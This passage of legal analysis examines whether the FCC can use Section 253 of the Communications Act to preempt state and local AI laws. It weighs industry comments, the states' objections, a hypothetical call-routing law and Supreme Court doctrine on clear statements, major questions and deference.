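A state law that effectively prohibits telecommunications service can still survive under subsection (b) or (c). Subsection (b) requires the law to treat competitors neutrally. Most AI laws meet this requirement easily, since a general rule about chatbots applies to large and small phone companies alike. The law must also be "necessary" for a purpose such as public safety or consumer rights, which is harder to show because a carrier can nearly always suggest a milder rule.

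Subsection (b) also protects requirements imposed by "a State." A city that wanted to use it to defend its own AI ordinance would probably have to argue that it was exercising power delegated by the state.

Subsection (c) covers managing streets and charging for their use, so it does not protect a law on deepfakes or rents. It could apply if a city attached AI conditions to a street permit. INCOMPAS argues that subsection (c) would not protect such conditions because they have nothing to do with managing a street. That seems correct, since a review of a company's algorithms is unrelated to the street, unlike a requirement that the company repair pavement it cut.

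Section 332(c)(7) fits AI laws even less. It says that "the regulation of the placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities may not prohibit wireless service or have that effect. The FCC applies the same test under both sections because Congress used nearly the same words in both. But Section 332(c)(7) limits only the regulation of where a tower or antenna goes and how a company builds or modifies it. In its wireless notice, the FCC paraphrases the two provisions together as a limit on "state and local laws." That paraphrase omits the words about placement, construction, and modification, which are the obstacle to applying Section 332(c)(7) to AI laws.

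In the January filing, the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, et al. call extending Section 332(c)(7) to AI "a blatantly unlawful expansion" of the FCC's authority. The language is strong, but the reading is right except in unusual cases, such as if a town refused tower applications from companies that used AI to prepare their coverage maps. Even then, Congress sent most disputes under the section to the courts, and the section has no counterpart to Section 253(d), which directs the FCC to preempt.

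### What the industry told the FCC

In paragraph 54 of the wireline notice, the FCC asked any provider that thought a state or local law had blocked its service to name the law and describe how it had actually or effectively done so. The FCC also asked the provider to explain why subsections (b) and (c) did not save the law and to supply any other facts the agency would need for a preemption case.

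INCOMPAS came closest to answering. Besides its list of AI tools for call routing, fraud detection and customer service, it gave company examples. Microsoft, for instance, uses AI to protect customers from scam calls. It also named five laws:

- **Colorado's SB 24-205**, a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems. INCOMPAS argues that its definitions are broad enough to cover a carrier's voice or fraud-detection tools. But the law was about decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The legislature also excluded networking software, spam and robocall filters, and fraud tools that don't use facial recognition, unless they play a substantial part in one of those decisions. The law had not taken effect when INCOMPAS filed, and Colorado has since rewritten it.
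- **California's SB 896**, which INCOMPAS says would make companies assess the impact of AI systems that pose a significant risk to consumers. The enacted version deals with state government. It has the state's emergency services office study the threat of generative AI to critical infrastructure, and it makes agencies disclose when they use generative AI to communicate with the public.
- **California's SB 53**, which makes the developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. INCOMPAS objects that it may spare foreign competitors, which is a complaint about AI developers and not about phone service.
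- **Texas's HB 2060**, which created an advisory council to review the use of AI. An advisory council can't prohibit anything.
- **New York City's Local Law 144**, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. A phone company may have to pay for an audit of the software that screens its job applicants, or it can hire people without the software.

INCOMPAS did not measure how any of these laws affect telecommunications. It wrote that AI rules "could" inhibit service and that permit conditions might do so "if enacted." It also urged the FCC to ask providers for specific examples of AI-related barriers, though the agency had just made much the same request.

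INCOMPAS gives more specific evidence in the same document's appendix on permit delays. It reports that Mahoning County, Ohio, wanted a $50,000 balance for the county's use and a second professional stamp on construction plans that added $300,000 to a provider's costs. The provider's customers gave up on the rest of the project. In Inglewood, California, a provider waited almost three years for its first permit. A carrier with that sort of record could satisfy *Level 3*, but the AI part of the comments contains no comparable evidence.

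Writing for the Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2025) listed network management, troubleshooting, self-repairing networks, and customer service as uses of AI that a patchwork of state laws could limit. The only AI law in the Chamber's wireline comments is Colorado's. The comments cite an estimate by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, that in 2030 the law would cost the state $5.5 billion in lost output on the technology development side and $7 billion among businesses that use AI. These forecasts cover Colorado's whole economy and include no separate figure for telecommunications. Corning, a glass and fiber maker, gave a more relevant figure in the proceedings that led to the 2018 orders, estimating that limiting antenna fees would cut deployment costs by $2 billion over five years.

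A month later, in the Chamber's comments on the wireless notice, Crenshaw (2025) repeated most of this but changed the legal basis. In November, the Chamber had asked the FCC to preempt sweeping AI laws because they frustrate the federal government's aim of deploying advanced technology. In December, it tied the request to the FCC's duty "regarding laws that inhibit the provision of telecommunications service." The new basis is much closer to the statute, but the evidence was the same.

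CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, warned of bills still before state legislatures, according to Telecompetitor's *Local AI regulation enters into debate over reducing barriers to wireless infrastructure*. A pending bill binds no one, so it shows only a "mere possibility." The same is true of INCOMPAS's count of more than 1,080 state AI bills introduced in 2025.

According to the January filing, the CPAC Foundation, an affiliate of the Conservative Political Action Conference, suggested that state requirements for AI studies, audits or disclosures can work as "indirect moratoria." The FCC has ruled against unofficial construction freezes as well as official ones, but it defined the unofficial kind as delays so unreasonable or indefinite that they discourage companies from applying for permits or keep them from building. An audit of an AI system causes no such delay unless it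 must be finished before a company builds or switches on its network. The New York City audits, for instance, are unrelated to either step. The states also list Connect AI among the supporters of preemption in the wireline docket and fault it, INCOMPAS and the Chamber for failing to define AI.

The industry's case is stronger if it rests on the combined burden of state AI laws, but *City of Portland* is a weak precedent for that argument. There, the FCC persuaded the Ninth Circuit to accept the reasoning in its 2018 order that small fees, each tolerable alone, could together prohibit service. A national carrier could reasonably worry that fifty slightly different AI laws might do the same, since it would have to pay lawyers to compare them all and might then withhold a useful tool everywhere. But the fees in the 2018 order were charged on each antenna, so they rose as carriers built the infrastructure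 Congress wanted. A general AI law imposes compliance costs on carriers, banks and hospitals alike, and nothing in the comments indicates that a carrier's costs rise when it builds more network.

A coalition of local government groups made a similar point in reply. Telecompetitor quotes the coalition as saying that broad AI laws are not "telecommunications regulations" merely because phone companies use AI too. This slightly overstates the law, because Section 253(a) covers any state or local "legal requirement," whatever its subject. The better argument is that a general law rarely has the effect of prohibiting telecommunications service, which is what the section forbids.

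### Four kinds of law from the states' list

The attorneys general say that none of the laws they list is "remotely related" to limiting how telecommunications networks start up or operate. Looking at one statute of each main kind is a way to check this claim.

Since July 1, 2024, Florida has required a disclaimer on AI-made political ads that appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the ad's maker meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. Whoever paid for, sponsored or approved the ad is responsible. The law requires nothing of a phone company that carries the ad, so it doesn't materially inhibit the company's service, and there would be no effect to prove under *Sprint*. The FCC would therefore never reach subsection (b). If it did, honest elections could plausibly count as part of the public welfare, though the statute's drafters probably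 didn't have elections in mind.

A deepfake law that made carriers inspect and block content might effectively prohibit service, but states that pass such laws face challenges under other federal law first. In 2025, without any involvement by the FCC, a federal judge struck down a California law that made large online platforms remove or label election deepfakes. He relied on Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

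**Chatbot disclosure.** Utah's law, in force since May 2025, covers mental health chatbots. The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI before they first use the chatbot, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. No phone company needs a mental health chatbot to provide phone service. Maine's broader law, also from 2025, requires notice when a business uses a chatbot in a way that could mislead a consumer into thinking it is a person. That would cover the virtual agents INCOMPAS describes. The phone company would have to add a sentence to its chat window, which is not a material burden under any reading of the test, and telling customers who or what they are talking to clearly safeguards consumers.

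**Rent-setting software.** The states' footnote on this subject is the weakest in the filing. It cites a Colorado bill that failed in 2024, bills from four other states, and, apparently by mistake, Florida's deepfake statute. But New York did pass a law, with an effective date of December 15, 2025, two days before the date on the states' filing. It forbids landlords to set rents with software that pools data from several landlords and recommends prices, and it forbids companies to run the software for that purpose. RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, sued in November 2025 on free speech grounds. A carrier challenging the law under Section 253 would fail both versions of the test, because the law restricts landlords and their suppliers, and its only link to telecommunications is that the software, like nearly all software, uses the internet.

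The states' claim is weakest for laws that let people opt out of automated decisions, because a phone company can be the one making the decision. Oregon's privacy law, which has applied to most large businesses since July 2024, lets people opt out of automated profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions on "access to essential goods and services." Those services could well include phone service. If a carrier used software to predict who won't pay their bills and refused them a monthly plan, an Oregon customer could arguably opt out of the profiling.

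The carrier might then have to review some applicants by hand, ask for a deposit or sell them prepaid service. Those steps cost money and directly concern the sale of telecommunications, so the law's connection to it is more than remote. But the law looks far from a material inhibition, since the carrier can serve every customer it served before, and Oregon lets companies keep using data to prevent fraud. To win under *Sprint*, the carrier would need figures showing that opt-outs had made service in Oregon seriously harder to provide. If it somehow produced them, subsection (b) should still protect the law as a consumer safeguard. Because subsection (b) requires neutrality, a carrier might object that the law favors its small competitors by exempting businesses that handle data on few people, but that objection seems weak.

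The states' list also includes laws about telephones, which makes "remotely" a strange word choice. Under the heading of scams, they cite statutes from Florida, Oklahoma and Maryland that restrict automated sales calls. These laws apply to the companies that place the calls, not to the carriers that connect them, so they don't stop anyone from providing phone service. Congress has also accepted laws like these, providing in the federal robocall statute that nothing in it preempts state bans on automatic dialing systems.

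### A hypothetical law that the FCC could preempt

Suppose a state barred automated systems from routing communications traffic unless a human approved each decision. Such a law would give the FCC its strongest case for preemption. A carrier could not run a modern phone service under it, because phone networks choose a path for each call in well under a second.

The law would fail both versions of the test. It takes away something phone service needs, even though it doesn't mention a ban, like the rule in *Sprint*'s example that required every antenna to be underground. The carrier would not have to wait for the network to collapse, because an engineer could testify to what would happen on the first day.

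Subsection (b) probably wouldn't save the law. The law treats all carriers the same, and the state would argue that it protects the public. But slowing every call, including calls to 911, is hard to defend as necessary for public safety when the state could require testing or a manual override instead. Subsection (c) doesn't apply because the law doesn't manage public rights-of-way. The FCC could then preempt the law under Section 253(d), but only as far as necessary to correct the violation, so the law could remain in force for hospitals and warehouses.

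The states have no good answer to the routing example in either filing. They write that AI technologies are "users of telecommunications, not a candidate to undermine their deployment," and imagine a world in which "some form of AI" prohibits competition. But the FCC had asked whether *laws about AI* do this, not whether AI itself does. In the routing example, the state law harms a network that the AI helps.

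The attorneys general's argument that AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary software also weakens their case here. If they are right, a state legislature that defines AI loosely could unintentionally restrict routing software that carriers have used for decades.

A milder law would show how the two versions of the test differ. Suppose the state let automated routing continue but required a licensed engineer to approve each software update, which took about two weeks. Calls would still go through. The FCC could say that the state was materially inhibiting carriers from improving their service, which might be enough under the 2018 order. Under *Sprint* and *Level 3*, a carrier would have to show what harm the two-week delay had caused it, such as dropped calls or a new service it could not launch. The outcome would depend on evidence that nobody has yet had a reason to collect. If states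 start to regulate how carriers manage their networks, a case like this would be worth litigating.

### Whether subsection (b) protects the states too little

The attorneys general argue that subsection (b) gives them "no adequate protection" because it makes states justify their laws and because states' legitimate interests in AI go well beyond the purposes Congress listed.

The objection about the burden is weak. A state needs subsection (b) only after someone has shown that its law prohibits telecommunications service or has that effect, and whoever claims an exception ordinarily has to prove it. The FCC had also asked commenters to explain why subsection (b) or (c) did *not* save the laws they complained about, so in this inquiry the industry had to address the exceptions first.

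The objection about the listed purposes is partly right. Subsection (b) would probably save much of what the states say is at risk. Chatbot disclosure, scam laws and opt-out rights all protect consumers, including tenants, and limits on AI-generated explicit material protect public safety and welfare. But some other laws are harder to fit within the listed purposes. California restricts digital replicas of dead performers to benefit their heirs, who are not acting as consumers. New York City's audit law protects job applicants, and it is a city law rather than a state one. A state could call all of this "public welfare," but it would depend on the FCC and the courts to interpret that phrase broadly and "necessary" leniently.

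How much the narrowness of subsection (b) matters depends on how subsection (a) is read. If a carrier has to prove a material interference with its service, then laws on dead performers and hiring would not need an exception, and the narrowness of subsection (b) would hardly affect the states. If the FCC instead accepted the industry's looser theories, under which compliance costs or discouraged investment are enough, nearly every state law that touches AI would need one. The states are right that the list in subsection (b) would then be much too short, since Congress wrote it to preserve only a few state powers over phone companies. Their complaint works best as a reason to read subsection (a) narrowly.

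## Whether Congress gave the FCC this power

The states' third argument is that Congress never authorized the FCC to override state AI laws, and that a court would want unusually clear wording before finding such a power in the Communications Act. The attorneys general make most of this argument in a single paragraph of the December filing, which combines two rules. Under the clear-statement rule, Congress must be unmistakably clear if it means to upset the usual balance between federal and state power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Both rules would help the states a great deal against a ruling as broad as the question in paragraph 53, but not much against a ruling about the AI that carriers use inside their networks, because Congress did say clearly that states may not block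 phone service.

### From state judges to city phone companies

The states take the clear-statement rule from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991). Missouri's constitution made most state judges retire at 70, and two of them sued the governor under the federal law against age discrimination. That law covered states as employers but excluded appointees "on the policymaking level," and it was unclear whether that exclusion applied to judges. The U.S. Supreme Court resolved the doubt in Missouri's favor. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state's choice of who may serve as its judges is "of the most fundamental sort for a sovereign entity." A court should therefore not conclude that Congress interfered with that choice unless Congress made its intention unmistakable.

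O'Connor said this choice went beyond the areas states traditionally regulate, and she accepted that Congress may legislate in those areas too. For those areas, she quoted an older rule that Congress should make its intention "clear and manifest" before a court treats a statute as displacing the states' historic powers. She called the two approaches similar, but the older one is less strict in practice and fits a state law on chatbots or rents better than the rule the attorneys general quote.

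The Supreme Court also applied *Gregory* to Section 253 in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). In 1997 Missouri had barred its cities and other political subdivisions from selling telecommunications service. A group of cities and city-owned utilities asked the FCC to preempt the law because Section 253(a) protects "the ability of any entity" to provide service. The FCC criticized Missouri's policy but refused to preempt it, and the Eighth Circuit then ruled unanimously for the cities. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Missouri and its attorney general, Jay Nixon.

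Justice David Souter gave two reasons. First, preemption would have strange results when a government was regulating itself. If the FCC struck down a ban on city phone companies, a city would still need money and a state law authorizing it to run one. A state that had let its cities into the business could never withdraw that permission, because the withdrawal would itself be a prohibition. Second, "any entity" could mean any private entity, so Congress had not spoken as clearly as *Gregory* requires. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result on the second ground alone.

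The rule is hard to satisfy when it applies. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens noted that the country had more than 2,000 publicly owned electric utilities and just over 230 investor-owned ones. Everyone in the case accepted that Congress meant Section 253 to protect utilities in general, and Congress had heard a public utility's manager testify about the competition public utilities could offer. The Court still held that "any entity" was not clear enough to cover public utilities.

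The FCC sided with Missouri in that case, so the agency would find it awkward to play down *Gregory* now. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Federal Petitioners* argued on the FCC's behalf that preempting Missouri's law would be "a serious intrusion on state sovereignty" and that *Gregory* therefore governed the reading of Section 253(a).

But *Nixon* gives little support to state laws that regulate private companies. Souter contrasted Missouri's law with the usual case, in which federal law displaces a state rule for a private business. If federal law preempts a state's limits on cigarette advertising, the seller can advertise, and "state law just drops out." A state limit on AI in a phone network would drop out in the same way. The Supreme Court also read the words "have the effect of prohibiting" as a sign that Congress was willing to preempt laws that hide or never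 mention their effect on phone service. So a state can't protect an AI law from Section 253 just by leaving telephones out of the text.

### Congress did write a preemption clause

The industry can also reply that Congress has already made the clear statement the states are asking for. Congress named state and local statutes, regulations and every other "legal requirement" in Section 253(a), and in subsection (d) it told the FCC to preempt those that violate the section. Trusty (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, called acting against such requirements a duty and urged her colleagues not to hesitate where the record supports it. All of her examples were construction freezes, permit delays and fees, and she did not mention AI.

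Courts don't always start with a presumption against preemption. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin Cal. Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Puerto Rico law for restructuring the debts of its public utilities. The Court held that the federal Bankruptcy Code, which forbids states to create such schemes, preempted the law. Because Congress had written an express preemption clause, the Court treated the clause's plain wording as the best evidence of Congress's intent and applied no presumption against preemption. The point may still have seemed unsettled, because three years later the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) filed a brief in another case asking the Court to make clear that no such presumption applies to express clauses.

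After *Franklin*, states probably cannot invoke the milder presumption against preemption for AI laws that bind private companies. They can probably still invoke *Gregory* for laws about how a state runs its own government, because the Court applied *Gregory* to this same express preemption clause in *Nixon*.

Losing the presumption may not hurt the states much, since the subsection's plain wording already favors them. Requiring a disclaimer on a political deepfake doesn't block phone service. The attorneys general quote the subsection in full but spend more effort arguing about how clearly Congress must speak than analyzing the text.

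### Whether this is a major question

The states cite *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) for the major questions doctrine. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told large employers to require Covid-19 vaccination or regular testing, a rule the government expected to cover 84 million workers. The Supreme Court put the rule on hold. SCOTUSblog reported that the majority emphasized that Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to use powers "of vast economic and political significance." Congress had let OSHA set workplace safety standards. Although Covid-19 was a risk in many workplaces, people could catch it anywhere they gathered, so the majority saw the rule as a general public health measure.

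The attorneys general cite the case but don't draw the comparison, which would help their argument. Phone companies use AI, but so do hospitals, banks and law firms. If OSHA could not regulate a risk found everywhere just because it also exists at work, the FCC would have trouble displacing state laws about a technology used everywhere just because carriers also use it.

Their other citation, *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), fits less well. The U.S. Supreme Court considered an FCC policy that excused every long-distance carrier except AT&T from filing its rates with the agency. Congress had required carriers to file rates but had let the FCC "modify any requirement" in that section. Scalia wrote for five justices that to modify something is to change it moderately, and that the FCC had dropped the statute's central requirement for 40% of a major sector. The case is a useful warning to an agency that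 wants to base a large power on one word. But the FCC had used that word to excuse companies from a duty Congress imposed, while a ruling on state AI laws would at least claim to enforce a prohibition Congress wrote.

Five weeks after the January filing, the U.S. Supreme Court divided over the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it ruled 6-3 that a 1977 emergency powers law allowing the president to "regulate" importation does not let him impose tariffs. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute and saw no need for the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous."

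The major questions doctrine still seems likely to constrain a domestic agency like the FCC. The principal dissent, by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and joined by Thomas and Samuel Alito, proposed an exception for foreign affairs, which would not help the FCC defend a ruling on state chatbot laws. All three dissenters had joined Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in 2023, when the Court used the doctrine to strike down the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

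The states can also draw an argument from the tariff case that doesn't depend on the doctrine. In a part of the opinion that six justices joined, Roberts wrote that no president had ever found a tariff power in the 1977 law, and called this strong evidence that the power does not exist. The FCC has had Section 253 since 1996 and had never used it against a state law about what software may do. The comparison is imperfect because tariffs long predated the 1977 law, while most state AI laws are only a few years old, so the FCC had fewer chances to use the power. But states had been regulating telemarketing, privacy and online fraud for most of the time since 1996, and the agency left those laws alone.

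The economic stakes also matter. Roberts compared the tariffs with earlier major questions cases, one of which involved "billions of dollars in compliance costs." The Chamber of Commerce more or less conceded that the stakes are high for AI when it gave the FCC its forecasts for Colorado's law. A business group that wants sweeping preemption has every reason to describe state AI laws as a national economic problem, but a court will expect clearer authorization the bigger that problem looks.

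A narrow ruling would be harder to attack on this ground. If the FCC preempted only a law like the hypothetical ban on unsupervised call routing, few people outside the industry would notice, and the agency would be removing an obstacle to phone service, as Congress directed in Section 253(d). The doctrine applies to large powers claimed from vague language, not to a modest power based on reasonably direct language. The states could object that a first ruling on AI would invite others, but a court would normally consider those rulings when they were issued.

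### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For forty years after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible, even if the judges thought another reading was better. This gave agencies in the FCC's position another advantage. Lawyers used to argue under *Chevron* about phrases like "have the effect of prohibiting."

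In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. It held that the Administrative Procedure Act leaves questions of law to judges, who must find the best reading of a statute for themselves. It added that deferring to an agency is perhaps least appropriate when the question is how far the agency's own power extends, which is the question the states raise. The attorneys general do not cite the case in their December filing, although it is probably the most useful recent decision they could have cited on this point.

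The FCC could still rely on its earlier interpretations and past court rulings. Judges may give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. The "materially inhibits" test dates from 1997, a year after Congress enacted Section 253, so it has a reasonable claim to that weight. A new theory about AI laws would have no such history. The Supreme Court also left in place the results of earlier cases decided under *Chevron*. Deference alone is therefore not a reason to overturn the Ninth Circuit's approval of the FCC's 2018 limits on antenna fees, but other courts need not extend that ruling to AI.

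Congress can also expressly delegate a decision to an agency, and courts will respect that. Under subsection (d), the FCC must preempt if it "determines" that a state requirement violates the section. The FCC could argue that "determines" gives it some latitude. The argument is fairly good for findings of fact, such as how much a rule on automated routing delays calls, because judges still give weight to an agency's views on technical matters within its expertise. It is much less convincing for deciding what "telecommunications service" means or how far the prohibition in subsection (a) reaches.

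### The lawyer and the chatbot

The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. In the December filing, Arizona, California, Colorado, and other states first cite the amendment as a reason to read Section 253 narrowly, since a very broad reading would raise constitutional doubts. They then argue that preemption would violate the amendment by intruding on core state functions. Their main example is again a state court disciplining a lawyer over citations invented by a chatbot.

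The Tenth Amendment adds very little to the states' case for most of the laws they want to protect. Congress may regulate interstate commerce, and O'Connor wrote in *Gregory* that when it acts within its powers it "may impose its will on the States." If Section 253 preempts a state's rule on AI in phone networks, the Tenth Amendment won't protect that rule. The attorneys general also warn that companies could use AI as a defense against consumer protection suits. That would seriously intrude on their work, but Congress intrudes in the same way whenever it preempts a state consumer law, and courts generally allow it.

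Court discipline is closer to *Gregory*. A court that punishes a lawyer for false citations is protecting its own proceedings, much as Missouri was deciding who could serve as a judge. The justices in that case left open whether Congress could ever use its commerce power to override a state's qualifications for its officials. If the FCC tried to stop a court from disciplining a lawyer, it would almost certainly lose.

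Paragraph 53 can't plausibly be read to cover punishing lawyers for invented citations, though. Such punishment is barely a rule about AI, since a judge would also punish a lawyer who made up cases without any software. Even if it counts as one, it would still have to prohibit wireline telecommunications service, outright or in effect. The lawyer is not a carrier, and the carrier delivers the brief whether or not the cases in it exist. Even under INCOMPAS's theory about demand for fiber, someone would have to argue that requiring lawyers to check their citations reduces the number of phone lines.

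The courtroom example rebuts the theory that the FCC may preempt oversight of anything involving AI, since it would be absurd for a federal agency to gain power over a courtroom because someone there used a chatbot. But the FCC had not adopted that theory. A reader who knows Section 253 may conclude that the states had to exaggerate, although they didn't need to for most of their laws.

The attorneys general had better examples in the FCC's own record. INCOMPAS, a trade association, had named as barriers California's SB 896, which includes a disclosure rule for state agencies, and Texas's AI advisory council. Both laws concern how a state runs its own government. The attorneys general come close to this argument when they mention that governments can use AI to fight wildfires or reduce traffic, and quote *Nixon* on the "great skepticism" that courts owe to federal laws that interfere with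 a state's arrangements for governing itself. Applied to SB 896, that quotation would have been close to decisive, because under *Nixon* the FCC would need a much clearer statute than Section 253 to override California's rule on when its own agencies must disclose their use of AI.

### Fifty laboratories, fifty rulebooks

The states also defend their laws as experiments. They cite Justice Louis Brandeis, whose 1932 dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* popularized the idea that states can serve as laboratories for policy. The majority struck down the experiment, an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice. The Court later endorsed the idea in *Gregory*, where O'Connor listed innovation and experimentation among the advantages of a federal system, along with governments more sensitive to local needs.

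The attorneys general also quote a supporter inside the FCC, Commissioner Gomez. When the agency adopted the wireline notice in September 2025, she welcomed the effort to speed up construction but warned against second-guessing states that were "placing guardrails on AI." She said that states can be test labs for emerging technologies and called the FCC's authority in this area "dubious at best, particularly after recent court decisions." She did not name the decisions, but *Loper Bright* and the Sixth Circuit's broadband ruling that followed from it are obvious candidates. She also described the AI question as an attempt to fulfill "a failed congressional effort," a reference to the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had declined to pass that summer. One commissioner's doubts don't bind the agency, but they would help the states in court, if only by showing that the FCC had notice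 of the problem from the start.

The claim about experiments has some merit. After Colorado passed its law on high-risk AI systems in 2024, lawmakers in other states could see how companies reacted before writing their own laws, and Colorado has since rewritten its law. A mistake in a national rule would be harder to see because no state would have a different rule to compare it with, and Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. EPIC and its allies cited the amount of activity in state legislatures as evidence that preemption would be unpopular as well as unwise.

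The opposing argument is that one state's experiment with regulating a national network also affects customers in other states. If a carrier uses one system to route calls or detect fraud in every state, and one legislature restricts it, the carrier may change the system everywhere instead of running two. The strictest state then sets the rule for customers in the other 49, who have no vote there. Small carriers are also less able to afford to track the differences between state laws. This is a good argument for a single federal rule on AI inside networks, but it is much weaker for chatbot notices and political ads, where a company can often comply state by state and the phone network is unaffected.

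The argument for uniform rules is about what the law should be. Congress did not write Section 253 to make state law uniform, and the exceptions in subsection (b) leave room for state rules that differ. Justice Souter acknowledged in *Nixon* that state and local political choices would presumably produce a "crazy quilt" of rules on city phone companies where Section 253 did not preempt, but he did not treat that as a reason to read the section more broadly. In *MCI*, the FCC argued that its policy made phone service more efficient. The Supreme Court had "considerable sympathy" with that argument but said the agency's side should take it to Congress.

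## Whether the FCC can void a whole category of laws, and on what notice

If the FCC concluded that some state AI laws do block telecommunications service, it would still need a lawful way to act. It could preempt a particular law under subsection (d) of Section 253, or it could issue a declaratory ruling that a whole category of laws violates subsection (a). The attorneys general mostly fear a declaratory ruling, and their fourth argument is that the FCC's notices are too vague to support one. They are right that the notices are too vague for a ruling on state AI laws in general. The FCC could issue a more specific notice, but it would have much more trouble overcoming the lack of evidence that any state AI law has hindered a phone company.

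### Preempting one law

Congress set conditions on the FCC's power to preempt a particular law. Under subsection (d) of the U.S. Code section *Removal of barriers to entry*, the FCC must first give notice and take public comment. It must then decide whether "any statute, regulation, or legal requirement" of a state or locality violates subsection (a) or (b). If one does, the FCC must preempt "the enforcement of such statute," but only as far as needed to correct the violation.

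The FCC would have to name the law, hear the state's defense, and work out which part stops carriers from providing service. If one clause of a long AI statute did this, the FCC could block only that clause.

In its 2025 wireline inquiry, the FCC treated this kind of preemption as a later step. It asked for specific laws that it could consider preempting if it opened a proceeding on its own initiative. It also expected companies with complaints about local fees to file petitions under subsection (d), and asked whether to let its Wireline Competition Bureau decide them. So even on the FCC's own account, it could not go straight from the answers to paragraph 53 to an order against a law such as Colorado's AI law.

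### Declaring a category of laws unlawful

The FCC claims the broader power in paragraph 56 of the inquiry. It relies on its general powers under the Communications Act and on a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets an agency issue a declaratory order to end a controversy or "remove uncertainty." In the FCC's view, subsection (d) sets out what the agency must do about a specific law but doesn't stop it from explaining what subsection (a) means.

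The FCC first made this argument at length in its August 2018 Moratoria Order, which dealt with local freezes on construction permits. Opponents could cite *City of Rancho Palos Verdes v. Abrams* (2005), in which the Supreme Court said that when Congress provides one way to enforce a rule, it probably meant to exclude others. The agency replied that it was interpreting subsection (a), not enforcing it, and that it was not preempting any specific law.

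The FCC also pointed out that several federal appeals courts had let companies challenge local rules directly in court, so subsection (d) could not be the only way to enforce subsection (a). That is true, but it doesn't help the agency much, because the courts' ability to enforce subsection (a) doesn't show that Congress gave the FCC a second power to do so.

The FCC's practical argument is better. It said that without general rulings, it could only act against laws one at a time after states and cities had passed them, which would waste everyone's money. A general ruling would warn local officials in advance and settle "frequently arising, factually similar issues."

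Construction freezes fit that description because when a city stops accepting permit applications, nobody can build there, whether the city is in Oregon or Florida. State AI laws don't fit it, because they have no common effect on a phone company. One requires a disclaimer on political deepfakes, another bans rent-setting software, and another requires audits of hiring tools. The FCC defined a freeze by its effect on construction, but the category in paragraph 53 consists of laws that "govern or limit uses of AI," whatever their effect.

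Judge Daniel Bress described a similar mismatch when he dissented from the Ninth Circuit's approval of the FCC's 2018 fee limits. He imagined a small town that charges $500 for an antenna, one cent more than its costs, and a big city that charges $2,000, which only covers its costs. The FCC's approach would prohibit the town's fee and allow the city's, even though the city's fee does more to discourage construction. A ruling against state AI laws as a group would have this problem on a much larger scale.

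In the same 2018 document as its general rulings, the FCC said it would use case-by-case review for state and local laws that hold up rebuilding after a disaster, according to Broadband Communities' *FCC speeds access to utility poles to promote broadband 5G deployment* (2018). State AI laws vary more than these laws, which the FCC perhaps recognized were too varied for a single answer.

The FCC could more easily defend a narrower ruling, such as one declaring that a state may not require a human to approve each route a phone call takes. Laws in that category would all affect carriers in the same way, just as construction freezes all do.

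### What the Ninth Circuit approved

The Ninth Circuit's *City of Portland v. United States* (2020) is the FCC's best authority for general rulings under Section 253. The court upheld the Moratoria Order in full. Portland, the only city to press the challenge to that order, argued that it outlawed even harmless seasonal limits, such as rules against digging in frozen ground. The court read the order more narrowly and concluded that it did not bar customary limits on construction.

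They also stressed that the FCC had only laid out standards and had not preempted "any particular state or local requirement." Cities could still object later to how the FCC applied those standards to them.

The decision leaves the main question open. In the part of the opinion on the Moratoria Order, the judges did not mention subsection (d), so they did not decide whether that subsection limits the FCC's power to issue general rulings. They also deferred to the FCC's reading of the statute, which courts no longer do after *Loper Bright*. Later, when they rejected a constitutional challenge, they described the FCC as "preempting certain State and local policies." Since the judges who upheld the order described it as both interpreting subsection (a) and preempting state law, the difference between the two must be small.

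The FCC can cite two other appeals court decisions. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2012), the Fifth Circuit said that an agency can issue a declaratory ruling without a dispute between two parties. But according to the passage the FCC quotes, such rulings are for "concrete and narrow questions of law" with an immediate effect on specific situations. The question of whether state AI laws block phone service is neither concrete nor narrow. In *New York State Commission on Cable Television v. FCC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit let the FCC use a declaratory ruling to override state limits on who could offer a type of satellite television service. That case is closer to what the states fear, but the FCC was not acting under Section 253, which Congress wrote twelve years later.

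### The case for going one law at a time

Two Democratic commissioners have argued that subsection (d) requires the FCC to proceed case by case. Rosenworcel (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel*, dissented from the ruling on construction freezes because she saw "no way to square" it with subsection (d). She reasoned that if the FCC can condemn whole categories of laws under subsection (a), Congress had little reason to write a separate procedure for preempting them individually. Her example was Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, which limits digging up roads at the height of hurricane season and the tourist season. The Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of the order probably protects those limits from preemption, but it doesn't resolve her argument about the text.

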